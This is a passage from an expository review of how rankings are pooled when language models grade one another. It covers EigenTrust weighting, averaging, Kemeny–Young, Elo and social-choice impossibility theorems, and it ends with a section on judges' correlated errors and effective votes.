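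The strengths can be used to estimate how likely a judge would be to pick each answer if it saw the answers of all N candidates at once, although no judge ever does. Entry T_ij of the trust matrix is the probability that judge i would pick j's answer. Without ties, this is j's strength according to i divided by the sum of all candidates' strengths according to i, or s_ij / Σ_k s_ik. If two answers tie for best, the judge is assumed to choose between them at random.

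The last step is to apply EigenTrust to this matrix:

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

Chang and colleagues explain this formula as a rotating judgeship. One model judges the answers to a question, and the model whose answer it rates highest becomes the judge for the next question. In the long run, model j is the judge a fraction t_j of the time. To get t_j, the formula multiplies the fraction of the time each model i is the judge (t_i) by the probability that i picks j as the next judge (T_ij), then adds up the results.

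Here is an invented example with three models.

| Current judge | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B | Chance of picking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 90% | 10% |

A plain average of the rows puts B first with 53%, ahead of A with 37%, mainly because C's row gives B so much weight. But in the long run C is the judge only 10% of the time, since no judge picks it more often than that. A is the judge 50% of the time and B 40%, so A comes first. Whether A deserves first place depends on EigenBench's premise that a model that behaves well also judges well.

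EigenBench reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, as 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j), so a model with an average share gets 1500. In the main test, eight models made about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on kindness with 1551, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 1435. When these scores are converted back into shares, Gemini would be the judge about 17% of the time and Llama about 9%, so the top judge has only about twice the weight of the bottom one. The order depends on the values being judged. Kimi K2 came first on deep ecology and last on conservatism.

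*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) uses a related method to train models. Two models compete, and the others score both answers from 1 to 10. Each score counts in proportion to the judge's reputation, and the gap between the two answers' weighted averages helps determine how much the contestants' reputations change. As in EigenBench, a model gains influence as a judge by doing well as a contestant. But the weights depend on the order of the contests, whereas EigenTrust solves for all the models' scores together.

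### Averaging scores

Agents-as-Peers pools grades by simple averaging. In January 2026, Margalit and colleagues had twelve models each write 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Every model answered all 420 questions and then scored every answer from 1 to 10, with the models' names hidden and the answers in random order. A model's result is its average score from the other eleven, so the ranking uses 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 grades.

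Since the models also wrote the test, their choice of questions affects the ranking. Many models had the same ideas and nobody edited the questions, so the average gives popular puzzles extra weight. Merging copies and paraphrases leaves only 346 distinct tasks. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on those of others, but some models differed more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower.

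The order of the answers may matter too. When the researchers repeated the grading with a fixed order, the model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than it had with shuffled answers. The same model was always first, so the test can't show whether any other model would have gained as much.

Averaging also assumes that a 7 from one judge means the same as a 7 from another, but judges differ in severity, their tendency to give low grades to everyone. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that process both images and text graded one another's conversations, and changing the judge moved a score about as much as changing the model being graded.

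Differences in severity mostly cancel out when every model grades every other, because a harsh judge lowers all the other models' averages equally. Its own average is unaffected because it doesn't include its own grades. In a group of twelve, a judge that gives everyone 1.1 points less than it otherwise would lowers each rival's average by 0.1, which can change the ranking only when averages are close. Margalit and colleagues tried two corrections for severity. Putting each judge's grades on a common scale moved no model by more than two places, and estimating a fixed severity for each judge moved none by more than one. The top five stayed in the same order under both corrections.

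*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) also averages scores by default, but lets only judges from other companies grade a model. Its weighted version gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel, and to questions on which the candidates' scores vary widely. A question that every model answers well then counts for little, and so does a judge that grades at random. Unlike in EigenBench, a model that answers badly can still have full weight as a judge. But a judge that is right when most of the panel is wrong loses weight.

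### Finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements

The six models in *LLMs Judge Themselves* are three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models. Each model ranks all six anonymous answers to every question.

Gao and colleagues combine the judges' six rankings for each question with the Kemeny–Young method. For every possible order of the candidates, the method counts how many times a judge ranks a pair the other way round, and it picks the order with the lowest count. With six candidates, there are 720 orders to check.

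The three judges in the earlier example rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The order A, B, C matches the first judge and disagrees with each of the others on two pairs, for a total of four disagreements. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B also have four each, and the remaining three orders have five. The method therefore leaves three orders tied and needs a tie-break to pick one. If the majorities in a three-candidate cycle differ in size, the method produces an order that goes against the smallest. Independence is the Arrow condition that the method violates.

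This produces one ranking per question. Gao and colleagues then average each model's position across all questions to get an overall ranking. This amounts to a Borda count in which each question is a voter, so the pipeline uses two pooling rules.

Ranking every answer takes a lot of work when there are many models, so the researchers also tried having each judge rank only three answers, chosen so that the comparisons still linked all six models. The results matched human preferences about as well as when judges ranked every answer.

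### Comparing the rankings with correct answers

Models could agree with one another and still be wrong, so these systems need an outside check. The simplest is to have the models grade answers to questions with known solutions.

Chang and colleagues had fifteen models answer GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Judges then saw the options that two models had chosen, without the answer key, and picked the better one. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 with the models' ranking by accuracy, which means that 12 of the 105 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

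The peer ranking placed the four weakest models correctly, and all its errors were among the eleven most accurate. It put Qwen3 Next 80B first, though that model was fourth on accuracy, and Kimi K2 eighth, though it was third on accuracy.

So the judges could recover most of the order without seeing the answers. The test is weaker evidence that weighting the judges helps, because the weights were so similar. The models' scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, and an equal share of trust would have been 0.067. A plain average of the judges' rows would probably have given much the same scores.

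Margalit and colleagues had their twelve models grade one another's answers to 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 611 math problems from GSM8K. The average grades correlated with accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. Models' grades for their own answers correlated much less with accuracy, at 0.538 on TruthfulQA. Most of the models were nearly perfect on GSM8K, which left little difference between them to rank, and the rank correlation was lower, at 0.763. Both tests date from 2021 and are public, so some of the answers may have been in the judges' training data.

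Other peer-grading systems have produced similar results. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), the average grades that models received for their reasoning on medical questions correlated at 0.91 with their accuracy, although the reported p-value of 0.034 implies that there were only five models. Apartsin and Aperstein tested their weighted method on thirteen models and got a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order.

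### Comparing the rankings with human judgments

Peer grading is most useful for questions without an answer key. For these questions, the usual check is to compare the models' grades with human grades, but people also disagree with one another.

One of the researchers behind Agents-as-Peers graded 540 answers to the questions that the models had written. These grades had a correlation of only 0.520 with the average grades from the models' peers. This figure isn't comparable to the correlations of about 0.9, so it doesn't show that models are much worse at judging open-ended answers than factual ones. The correlations of about 0.9 compare the overall averages of twelve models, and errors on individual answers largely cancel out in an average. The 0.520 compares single answers, so errors don't cancel out in the same way, including those of the one human grader. The researcher's grades also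 had little variation for the peers' grades to match, since 90% of the larger set of 588 answers that the researcher graded received at least 7 out of 10.

For EigenBench, seven people, including some of the authors, each made about 400 choices between answers on the kindness criteria. Chang and colleagues worked out how each person and each AI judge would divide one unit of trust among the models. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in the trust they gave each model. The average distance between a person and a model was 0.313, which means one of them would have to move about 16% of its trust to match the other.

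The researchers also report an average distance of 0.313 between two people, and conclude that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another's. But their average includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros, it is about 0.366, so the people were closer on average to the models than to one another. This may be partly because the estimates for people were noisier, since each used hundreds of choices, while each model's used thousands. Noise increases the measured distance between two people because both estimates are noisy. When a person is compared with a model, most of the noise comes from the person's estimate.

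Larger groups of people have provided better checks on the models' rankings. Zhao and colleagues recruited 102 people online, who made 1,343 comparisons between answers from nine of the 20 models. The council's ranking of those nine had a correlation of 0.92 with the people's ranking.

Gao and colleagues compared their peer rankings of six models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on pairs of answers. Out of 15 pairs of models, the peer rankings ordered one pair differently from the public on GSM8K and one on creative writing, two each on GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, and four on the Chinese exam C-Eval. Ranking the models by accuracy matched public preferences far less well than peer ranking did on GSM8K, GPQA and C-Eval, but better on MMLU. With so few models, swapping a single pair changes Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between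 rankings, by 0.13, so the differences between subjects may not mean much.

### How much the pooling rule matters

Margalit and colleagues also ranked their twelve models with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how likely one player is to beat another. After a game the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and an upset moves more points than an expected win. Whenever one judge had scored two answers to the same question, the researchers counted this as a game won by the model whose answer scored higher. This gave 254,195 games, about a third of them ties. The Elo ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.755 with the ranking by average score, although both came from the same grades.

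One reason is that an average reflects the size of the differences, while Elo counts only wins. Suppose three judges give x scores of 8, 8 and 8, and give y scores of 9, 9 and 3. x has the higher average, 8 to 7, but y wins two of the three comparisons.

Another reason is that Elo depends on the order of the games. The researchers let each game move a rating by up to 32 points, so on the usual chess scale, the last 15 or so games between evenly matched players affect their ratings about as much as all the earlier games together. Each model took part in more than 40,000 comparisons, so its final rating reflects only a tiny part of the evidence. Some of the disagreement with the averages is therefore probably noise, and the researchers treat Elo only as a rough check. A statistical model like EigenBench's, fitted to all the comparisons at once, would be a fairer test of how much is lost by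 counting only wins.

Gao and colleagues compared several rules on the same rankings. For each question in a general test written by GPT-4, they correlated the pooled ranking with the public's overall ranking of the models. Their results include the following.

| Method | Mean correlation | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny–Young | 0.367 | 0.571 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head majority wins) | 0.342 | 0.514 |
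| Borda count | 0.302 | 0.514 |
| Best single judge on each measure | 0.313 | 0.371 |
| Instant runoff (repeatedly drops the model with the fewest first places) | −0.151 | −0.143 |

Kemeny–Young did best, but its lead was too small to establish which rule is best. The correlations varied widely from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With Kendall's tau instead, another rule had a slightly higher mean. Pooling also looks weaker by mean than by median, since the Borda count's mean is slightly lower than the best single judge's.

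The correlations could be low even if the judges grade well, because the public's ranking is the same for every question. When a usually weak model gives the best answer, judges who notice will disagree with that ranking. The instant-runoff result is harder to explain, because a random order would have a correlation of about zero. With only six judges, many models get no first-place votes, so the result may depend on how the researchers broke ties.

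In *Language Model Council*, the pooling rule affected how certain the ranking looked. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. It was 74% when they took a majority vote of the judges on each comparison, and 90% when they counted every judge's vote separately. But counting the votes separately treats 20 judges as 20 independent pieces of evidence, and judges that make the same mistakes provide fewer.

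The choice of rule still matters with newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, including its own. Average scores and average ranks put the models in the same order, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-5.6 Terra second, Gemini 3.7 Flash third and GPT-5.6 Sol fourth. Counting first places instead moves Sol up to third and drops Flash behind Claude Sonnet 5 as well, because Sol came first in 8.3% of the rankings and Flash in only 1.3%.

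Flash usually did well but rarely came first, while Sol's results were more uneven. A hospital that wanted a dependable assistant might reasonably prefer to rank models by their average, and someone who planned to pick the best of several models' answers might care more about first places. Neither method tests whether the judges were right about the medicine, and Ansari and colleagues had not yet completed their physician review.

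## Which theorems cover scores, full rankings and pairwise verdicts?

The 2004 and 2008 theorems are about judges who either endorse a candidate or don't. AI judges usually give more detailed grades, but they sometimes add yes-or-no verdicts. The judges in Agents-as-Peers, for example, could attach labels such as "clear_correct" or "hallucination" to each score. If Margalit and colleagues had counted each "clear_correct" as an endorsement, every question would have produced an endorsement graph, and both theorems would cover any rule that had to rank the models from every such graph. Treating "hallucination" as a complaint wouldn't avoid the 2004 theorem, which also holds for mixtures of praise and complaint.

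Scores, full rankings and pairwise verdicts carry more information than endorsements. With this extra information, some of the impossibility results no longer apply and new ones do.

### Complete rankings

Arrow's theorem requires at least three alternatives and judges who may submit any ranking of them. The judges may themselves be among the alternatives, so the theorem applies directly to *LLMs Judge Themselves*, in which six models each rank six answers, including their own. Any rule that always turns such rankings into a collective ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator must sometimes order two models based on where judges placed a third. Both the Kemeny–Young method and the Borda count do this.

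The difficulty is greater when judges don't rank themselves. In *Impossibility Theorems on Mutual Evaluation*, Ando, Ohara and Yamamoto (2003) studied groups in which each member ranks everyone else, and found that several combinations of reasonable criteria lead to bad results. Even without Arrow's independence condition, a ranking may be unable to respect every unanimous verdict. Suppose that, among three models, A ranks B above C, B ranks C above A, and C ranks A above B. Only one model judges each pair, so every verdict is unanimous. But the three verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them.

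Larger groups have the same problem. Twelve models can be arranged in a circle so that each ranks the other eleven in clockwise order, starting with its neighbor. The ten other models then all rank any given model above the next one clockwise. A ranking that agreed with these verdicts would have to put every model above the next, all the way around the circle, which is impossible.

*Aggregating Incomplete Rankings* (Okumura, 2024) shows exactly when this problem arises. The condition uses a graph in which a line joins two candidates whenever at least one judge compares them. A rule can always respect unanimity if and only if, for every closed loop in the graph, some judge ranks all the candidates in it. Peers who don't rank themselves fail this condition, because a loop can pass through every model and no model ranks them all. Adding one outside judge who ranks everyone solves the problem.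 But if the rule must also satisfy independence, one of the judges who rank everyone must be a dictator, so a lone outside judge would dictate the ranking.

A weaker form of unanimity allows the rule to declare a tie when all the judges who compare x and y prefer x, but not to rank y above x. Okumura notes that the Borda count meets this condition. With twelve models, each judge gives 11 points to its first choice and 1 to its last. If the other ten judges all prefer x to y, x gains at least 10 points on y from them. The only other grades that affect the two scores are the ones x and y give each other, and these can favor y by at most 10 points, so y can catch up with x but never overtake it. In the circle, all twelve models tie. A rule that must also satisfy independence can only tie all the models, whatever the judges think.

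### When scores escape Arrow's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for scores unless they are comparable across judges. This is true even though scores, unlike rankings, distinguish a narrow preference, such as 9 against 8, from a wide one, such as 9 against 2.

If two judges' scales aren't comparable, stretching or shifting one of them shouldn't affect the pooled ranking, because it doesn't change what the judge thinks. Suppose a judge gives x a 9 and y an 8. If we multiply all of this judge's scores by 7 and subtract 54, x still has a 9, but y has a 2. The pooled ranking must be the same in both cases. Arrow's independence condition also lets the pooling rule use only the scores of x and y when it orders them, so it can use only which of the two each judge scored higher, and not by how much. The scores then give the rule no more information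 than rankings would, so Arrow's theorem applies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen's remedy was to let collective decisions use comparisons of welfare between people, which Arrow had rejected. Comparisons between graders' scores are easier to defend than comparisons of welfare, which nobody can observe directly, because graders can all use the same written standard. Agents-as-Peers, for example, assigned 10 to a correct and complete answer, 7 to 9 to a mostly correct one, 4 to 6 to a mixed one, and 1 to 3 to a mostly wrong one.

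Judges may apply a shared standard differently. Agents-as-Peers also told judges to score each answer independently, but to use at least three different scores whenever three or more answers differed in quality. A judge that follows the second instruction may lower an answer's score because of the other answers.

Morreau's *Grading in Groups* examines grades awarded by juries and expert panels. If all the graders are known to have the same thresholds, the pooled grades can sometimes reliably reflect their opinion. If the thresholds differ, Arrow's theorem can apply again, and the pooled grades may not reflect any collective view of which candidates are better.

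Even shared thresholds don't justify taking an average. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) considers grades from "Excellent" to "Poor" that a scientist might give to competing theories. Such grades can be compared, but adding or averaging them is meaningless because nothing fixes the distance between one grade and the next. The same doubt applies to scores from 1 to 10. Suppose x receives 10, 6 and 6, and y receives 7, 7 and 7. Then x has the higher average, 7.3 to 7. Ranking x first is right only if a rise from 7 to 10 is worth more than two drops from 7 to 6, and the written standard doesn't settle whether it is.

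The median, or middle grade, needs no such assumption and favors y by 7 to 6. If an odd number of judges with the same thresholds all grade every candidate, ranking by the median meets Arrow's conditions. It depends only on the grades of the candidates being compared, it respects unanimous preferences, and no judge is a dictator.

The 2008 theorem still applies when scores are comparable. A scale from 1 to 10 includes yes-or-no ballots as a special case, in which every judge gives only 1s and 10s. A rule for all possible tables of scores must also cover these tables, where it can't satisfy both weak transitivity and ranked independence. Sen's condition removes the obstacle that comes from pooling several opinions, but not the one that comes from judges also being candidates.

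### What happens when self-grades are dropped

If every judge grades every candidate, and a one-point difference means the same to each judge, differences in how harshly the judges grade don't affect how the candidates' averages compare.

A peer-grading system loses this protection when it drops self-grades, because the candidates no longer all have the same judges. Suppose judge A gives everyone a 6, while B and C give everyone an 8.

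| Judge | Grade for A | Grade for B | Grade for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, dropped) | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8 | (8, dropped) | 8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | (8, dropped) |
| Average from the others | 8 | 7 | 7 |

A comes first, although each judge gives the other two models the same grade, because only A's average leaves out A's low grades. If n models grade one another, a judge that is s points harsher than another gains s/(n − 1) points on it. With three models, this is half the difference in severity.

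The result can even go against a unanimous opinion. Suppose every judge, including A, now gives B half a point more. B's average rises to 7.5, but A still comes first with 8, although all three judges think B is better. Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, pointed out this kind of reversal and proved that no method that excludes self-grades can satisfy a short list of compelling conditions, including monotonicity, neutrality between candidates and a weak form of unanimity. They found no ideal way around the problem, though they thought some methods might be acceptable in most cases. The Borda count avoids this kind of reversal because every judge gives out the same set of points, so no judge can be harsher than another.

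For a real system, we need to know how much the judges differ in severity and whether this changes the ranking. Margalit and colleagues found that their twelve judges differed markedly in severity. Models that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (the correlation between a model's peer score and the average grade it gave to others was −0.685). The researchers warn that twelve models are too few to show that better models are harsher judges.

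Another reason not to read it that way is that dropping self-grades automatically makes better models look less generous. Suppose three models grade one another and agree that they deserve 9, 8 and 7. The best model grades only the other two, so it gives an average of 7.5. The middle one gives an average of 8, and the worst gives 8.5. The correlation between quality and generosity is −1, although no judge is harsher than any other. Dropping self-grades also gives harsh judges an advantage, which strengthens this pattern.

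A better test is whether the ranking changes under the two corrections for severity that Margalit and colleagues tried. Rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread produced a ranking that correlated 0.979 with the original. With twelve models, that corresponds to one model moving past two others. Estimating a fixed severity for each judge gave a correlation of 0.993, which corresponds to a single swap between neighbors. On the 257 questions for which every score was available, rescaling did not change the ranking.

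So the judges' scores weren't strictly comparable, but differences in overall severity hardly affected this ranking. Severity would matter more in smaller groups, since a harsh judge's advantage shrinks as the group grows. Neither correction would detect a judge that is harsh only toward certain models.

Corrections for severity also violate Arrow's independence. Suppose one judge gives x, y and z scores of 8, 7 and 1, and another gives them 7, 8 and 7. The first judge prefers x by one point and the second prefers y by one point, so x and y tie on raw scores. Rescaling gives a one-point gap more weight when a judge's scores vary less, so y beats x. If the judges swap their grades for z, x beats y instead, although neither judge has changed its grades for x or y. A correction has to estimate a judge's scale from its grades for other candidates, but under independence those grades can't affect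 how x and y rank against each other.

### Pairwise verdicts and unequal opponents

A judge's severity matters less when it compares two answers, because even a harsh judge has to prefer one or call a tie. But pairwise comparison adds a problem, since some models may face stronger opponents than others.

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2018) proves that self-consistency and independence of irrelevant matches are incompatible postulates for rankings based on matches. Self-consistency rewards better results and stronger opponents. Independence of irrelevant matches means that the order of two players can't depend on a match between two others.

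The proof uses four players and four matches. Player 1 draws with players 2 and 4, player 2 draws with player 3, and player 4 beats player 3. Players 1 and 3 have the same opponents, but player 1 has better results, so self-consistency puts 1 above 3. For the same reason, it puts 4 above 2.

Players 1 and 2 each have two draws. Player 1's opponents are 2 and 4, and player 2's are 1 and 3. If 2 ranked at least as high as 1, then 4 would rank above 3, and player 1 would have drawn with the stronger pair. Self-consistency would then put 1 above 2, contradicting the assumption, so 1 must rank above 2.

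If player 3 beats player 4 instead, player 2 ranks above player 1 by the same argument. The only match that changed involved neither player 1 nor player 2, so the ranking violates independence of irrelevant matches.

Two familiar methods each satisfy one of the postulates. Adding up results, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, is unaffected by irrelevant matches. In the four-match example, it ties players 1 and 2 whether player 3 or player 4 wins the match between them. The least-squares method, which sets each player's rating to the average rating of its opponents plus its own average result, is self-consistent. It puts player 1 a quarter of a point ahead of player 2 if player 4 beats player 3, and a quarter of a point behind if player 3 wins.

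Csató thinks self-consistency is harder to reject than independence. Adding up results satisfies a weaker version of self-consistency that doesn't reward a player for having stronger opponents. But that reward is what matters when players with weak opponents can get many easy wins.

The conflict disappears in a round-robin tournament, where every pair of players meets equally often, because ranking players by their total results then satisfies both postulates. Any two players have the same opponents except for each other. If their totals are equal, they tie, so their opponents are equally strong and self-consistency does not require ranking one above the other. If one has better results, it has the higher total and ranks above the other.

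AI comparisons are often close to a round robin. In Agents-as-Peers, Margalit and colleagues had 254,195 of the 277,200 comparisons they would have had if every judge had scored every answer (ten judges on 420 questions for each of 66 pairs of models). *Language Model Council* was not a round robin, since it compared each model only with a fixed reference model. But the other models all had the same opponent, and Csató proved that if two players have met every other player equally often, a self-consistent method such as least squares can leave their order unaffected by matches among the others.

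The conflict is more likely to matter when a system makes fewer comparisons to save money. In the version of *LLMs Judge Themselves* where each judge ranks only three answers, some models may face stronger opponents than others. Combining separate results for each question doesn't fix this, because a method that scores each round on its own can miss differences in the strength of opponents, as Csató's two-round example showed.

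When models judge one another, every win is some judge's opinion, unlike a win in Csató's tournaments, and a transitive rule would give more weight to the opinions of better judges. A complete round robin gives everyone the same opponents, but it doesn't determine how much weight each judge should have, which is the main question about peer grading.

### Averaging and weighting by trust

Averaging satisfies independence, since the order of two models depends only on the grades they receive. It violates transitivity because a high grade from the best model counts no more than one from the worst. If every grade is 1 or 0, a model's average is its number of endorsements divided by its number of judges, and averaging becomes approval voting.

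By contrast, weighting judges with an eigenvector, as EigenTrust does, satisfies a form of transitivity, because trust from a higher-scoring judge adds more to a model's score. But the order of two models can then depend on how judges rate a third, since those ratings change the judges' weights.

Altman and Tennenholtz's 2008 theorem is stated for unweighted graphs, where an arrow is either present or absent, so it doesn't prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a system like EigenBench. Every entry in EigenBench's trust matrix is positive, because each answer has some chance of being the judge's favorite. Converting the matrix to an unweighted graph would put an arrow from every model to every other, however the judges rated them. The following argument, which is original and unpublished, extends the theorem to such matrices.

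Both postulates must account for amounts of trust. Transitivity applies when each portion of the trust x receives can be matched with an equal portion that y receives from a judge who ranks at least as high. Then y must rank at least as high as x, and strictly higher if one of y's judges outranks the judge it is matched with or if y has trust left over. Under ranked independence, the order of two models depends only on how much trust each receives from judges at each level of the ranking.

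Suppose five models divide their trust as follows.

| Judge | To a₁ | To a₂ | To b | To c | To d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5% | 5% | 15% | 1% | 74% |
| a₂ | 5% | 5% | 15% | 1% | 74% |
| b | 15% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 64% |
| c | 15% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 64% |
| d | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 84% |

Every judge trusts d most and c least, so transitivity puts d first and c last. Models a₁ and a₂ receive the same trust from every judge, so they must tie. The shares that a₁ and b receive have the same total, but a₁'s larger shares come from b and c, while b's come from a₁ and a₂. Model b must rank above a₁. If it did not, a₁ and a₂ would rank at least as high as b and strictly higher than c, so b's larger shares would come from higher-ranked judges and transitivity would put b above a₁, a contradiction. The order must therefore be d, then b, then a₁ and a₂ tied, then c.

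If every judge now moves 19 percentage points of trust from d to c, each gives c 20%, which is less than it gives d but more than it gives anyone else. So d stays first and c moves up to second. If a₁ did not rank above b, then b would rank at least as high as a₁ and a₂, and c would rank above both a₁ and a₂. The larger shares that a₁ receives from b and c would then come from better judges than the larger shares that b receives, so transitivity would put a₁ above b, contradicting the assumption. The order must therefore be d, then c, then a₁ and a₂, then b.

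In both cases, a₁ receives 5 points from the top judge, 15 from the next, 10 from the tied pair and 15 from the bottom judge. Model b receives 5, 5, 30 and 5 from the same levels. Ranked independence therefore requires a₁ and b to be in the same order in both cases, but transitivity reverses their order from one case to the other. So no rule defined on all trust matrices with only positive entries can satisfy both postulates.

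EigenTrust ranks b above a₁ before the change (6.1% to 5.7%) and below it afterwards (6.5% to 7.7%). A plain average gives them 9% each in both cases. The example is deliberately lopsided, with most of the trust going to d. In EigenBench's main test, the top model had only about twice the weight of the bottom one, which leaves less room for such reversals.

Some pipelines satisfy neither transitivity nor Arrow's independence. The Kemeny–Young method violates independence, and it isn't transitive because it gives all judges equal weight. The weighted version of *CoEval* weights judges by their agreement with the panel. It violates independence because a judge's grades for a third model can change that judge's weight, and it isn't transitive because ranking higher doesn't give a model more influence as a judge.

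The table matches each kind of grade to its theorem and shows how existing methods deal with the conflict.

| Kind of grade | Theorem | What no rule can always combine | What methods do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no endorsements among peers | 2004 and 2008 theorems | Transitivity with weak monotonicity, or weak transitivity with ranked independence | Approval voting gives up transitivity; PageRank gives up ranked independence |
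| Rankings of all models | Arrow | Independence with unanimity and no dictator | Kemeny–Young and Borda give up independence |
| Rankings of all models except oneself | Okumura | Strict respect for unanimity with a ranking free of cycles | Borda sometimes declares a tie against a unanimous preference |
| Scores that aren't comparable across judges | Sen | Independence with unanimity and no dictator | Corrections for severity give up independence |
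| Comparable scores among peers | 2008 theorem, applied to tables of 1s and 10s | Weak transitivity with ranked independence | Averaging, as in Agents-as-Peers, gives up transitivity |
| Pairwise verdicts with unequal opponents | Csató | Self-consistency with independence of irrelevant matches | Adding up results gives up self-consistency; least squares gives up independence; a round robin avoids the conflict |
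| Trust matrices with only positive entries | Unpublished extension of the 2008 theorem, argued above | Transitivity with ranked independence, both adapted to amounts of trust | EigenBench gives up ranked independence |

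## What changes when judges make the same mistakes?

The impossibility theorems make no assumption about why judges endorse the agents they do. When judges share errors, some graphs become more common and others rarer, but a ranking rule must still rank the agents in every graph. The postulates would still conflict even if certain judges were guaranteed to vote alike, because in both of the five-agent graphs that prove the 2008 theorem, a₁ and a₂ endorse the same agents as each other, and so do b and c.

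The impossibility does disappear when all the judges agree completely. Suppose every agent endorses the same group of agents, except that members don't endorse themselves. Transitivity then requires the members to tie for first place and everyone else, having no endorsers, to tie for last. Any two members x and y have the same endorsers, except that y endorses x and x endorses y. If x ranked above y, y would have the better endorsers and would have to rank above x. So x and y must tie, and their endorsers then match in rank. Weak monotonicity and both kinds of independence allow this ranking.

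The ranking may be wrong even when the judges agree. They may agree because the group is good or because they all make the same mistake, and the graph looks the same either way.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases. Including pairs where they gave different wrong answers, all nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Some of these mistakes are debatable, since 36 of the 51 came from the one-third of pairs on which people disagreed most.

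A model's agreement with itself isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed sets of 50 answers to the same question from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The rank correlations between agreement and correctness were only 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of the largest model's sets on graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and that shared answer was wrong in almost half of those sets.

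### Effective votes

When judges make the same mistakes, the reasons for wanting some of the postulates are weaker. For example, it seems obvious that an extra endorser should help a candidate because we assume each endorsement is new evidence, which is less true when the judges' mistakes are correlated.

To see how much new evidence a judge brings, suppose that n judges each estimate the quality of an answer. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the judges' average is then

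(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, a panel of n judges has n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) effective votes, a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The number falls from n when the errors are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.5, no panel is worth more than two votes.

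In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could raise this to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes predicted 94%. Questions that are hard for everyone explained only about 7% of the shortfall. The paper estimates that ten people would be worth 5.8 independent votes on the same questions.

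A larger panel did only slightly better. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the color is silver". The judges were seven models from different companies, each with three prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts and 0.34 between judges that used different models.

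The number of effective votes measures how noisy the panel's average is, but it doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half the questions, and the questions are split into four equal groups. In the first case, all three judges are wrong on one group, and only one judge is wrong on each of the other groups, a different one each time. In the second case, no judge is wrong on one group, and two judges are wrong on each of the others, a different pair each time. Any two judges' errors have zero correlation in both cases, so the number of effective votes is the same, but the whole panel is wrong on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

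*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that this gap matters in practice. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of 330 math problems, while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. When models answered 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but without the options, they all failed on the same ten. These results may not apply to judges, since the models were solving problems, and a model that can't solve a problem may still recognize a good answer to it.

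### When three endorsements are worth less than two

Suppose three sibling models endorse b and two unrelated models endorse c, and all five are equally accurate. A simple vote count ranks b first, 3 to 2. With Scarinci and colleagues' correlations, the siblings count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.53) = 1.46 effective votes and the unrelated models as 2 / (1 + 0.34) = 1.49, so the evidence slightly favors c.

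Other measurements leave b ahead. The table includes Chen's correlations from a mixture of math and general-knowledge tests.

| Source of the correlations | Same family | Different families | Effective votes for b | Effective votes for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarinci and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
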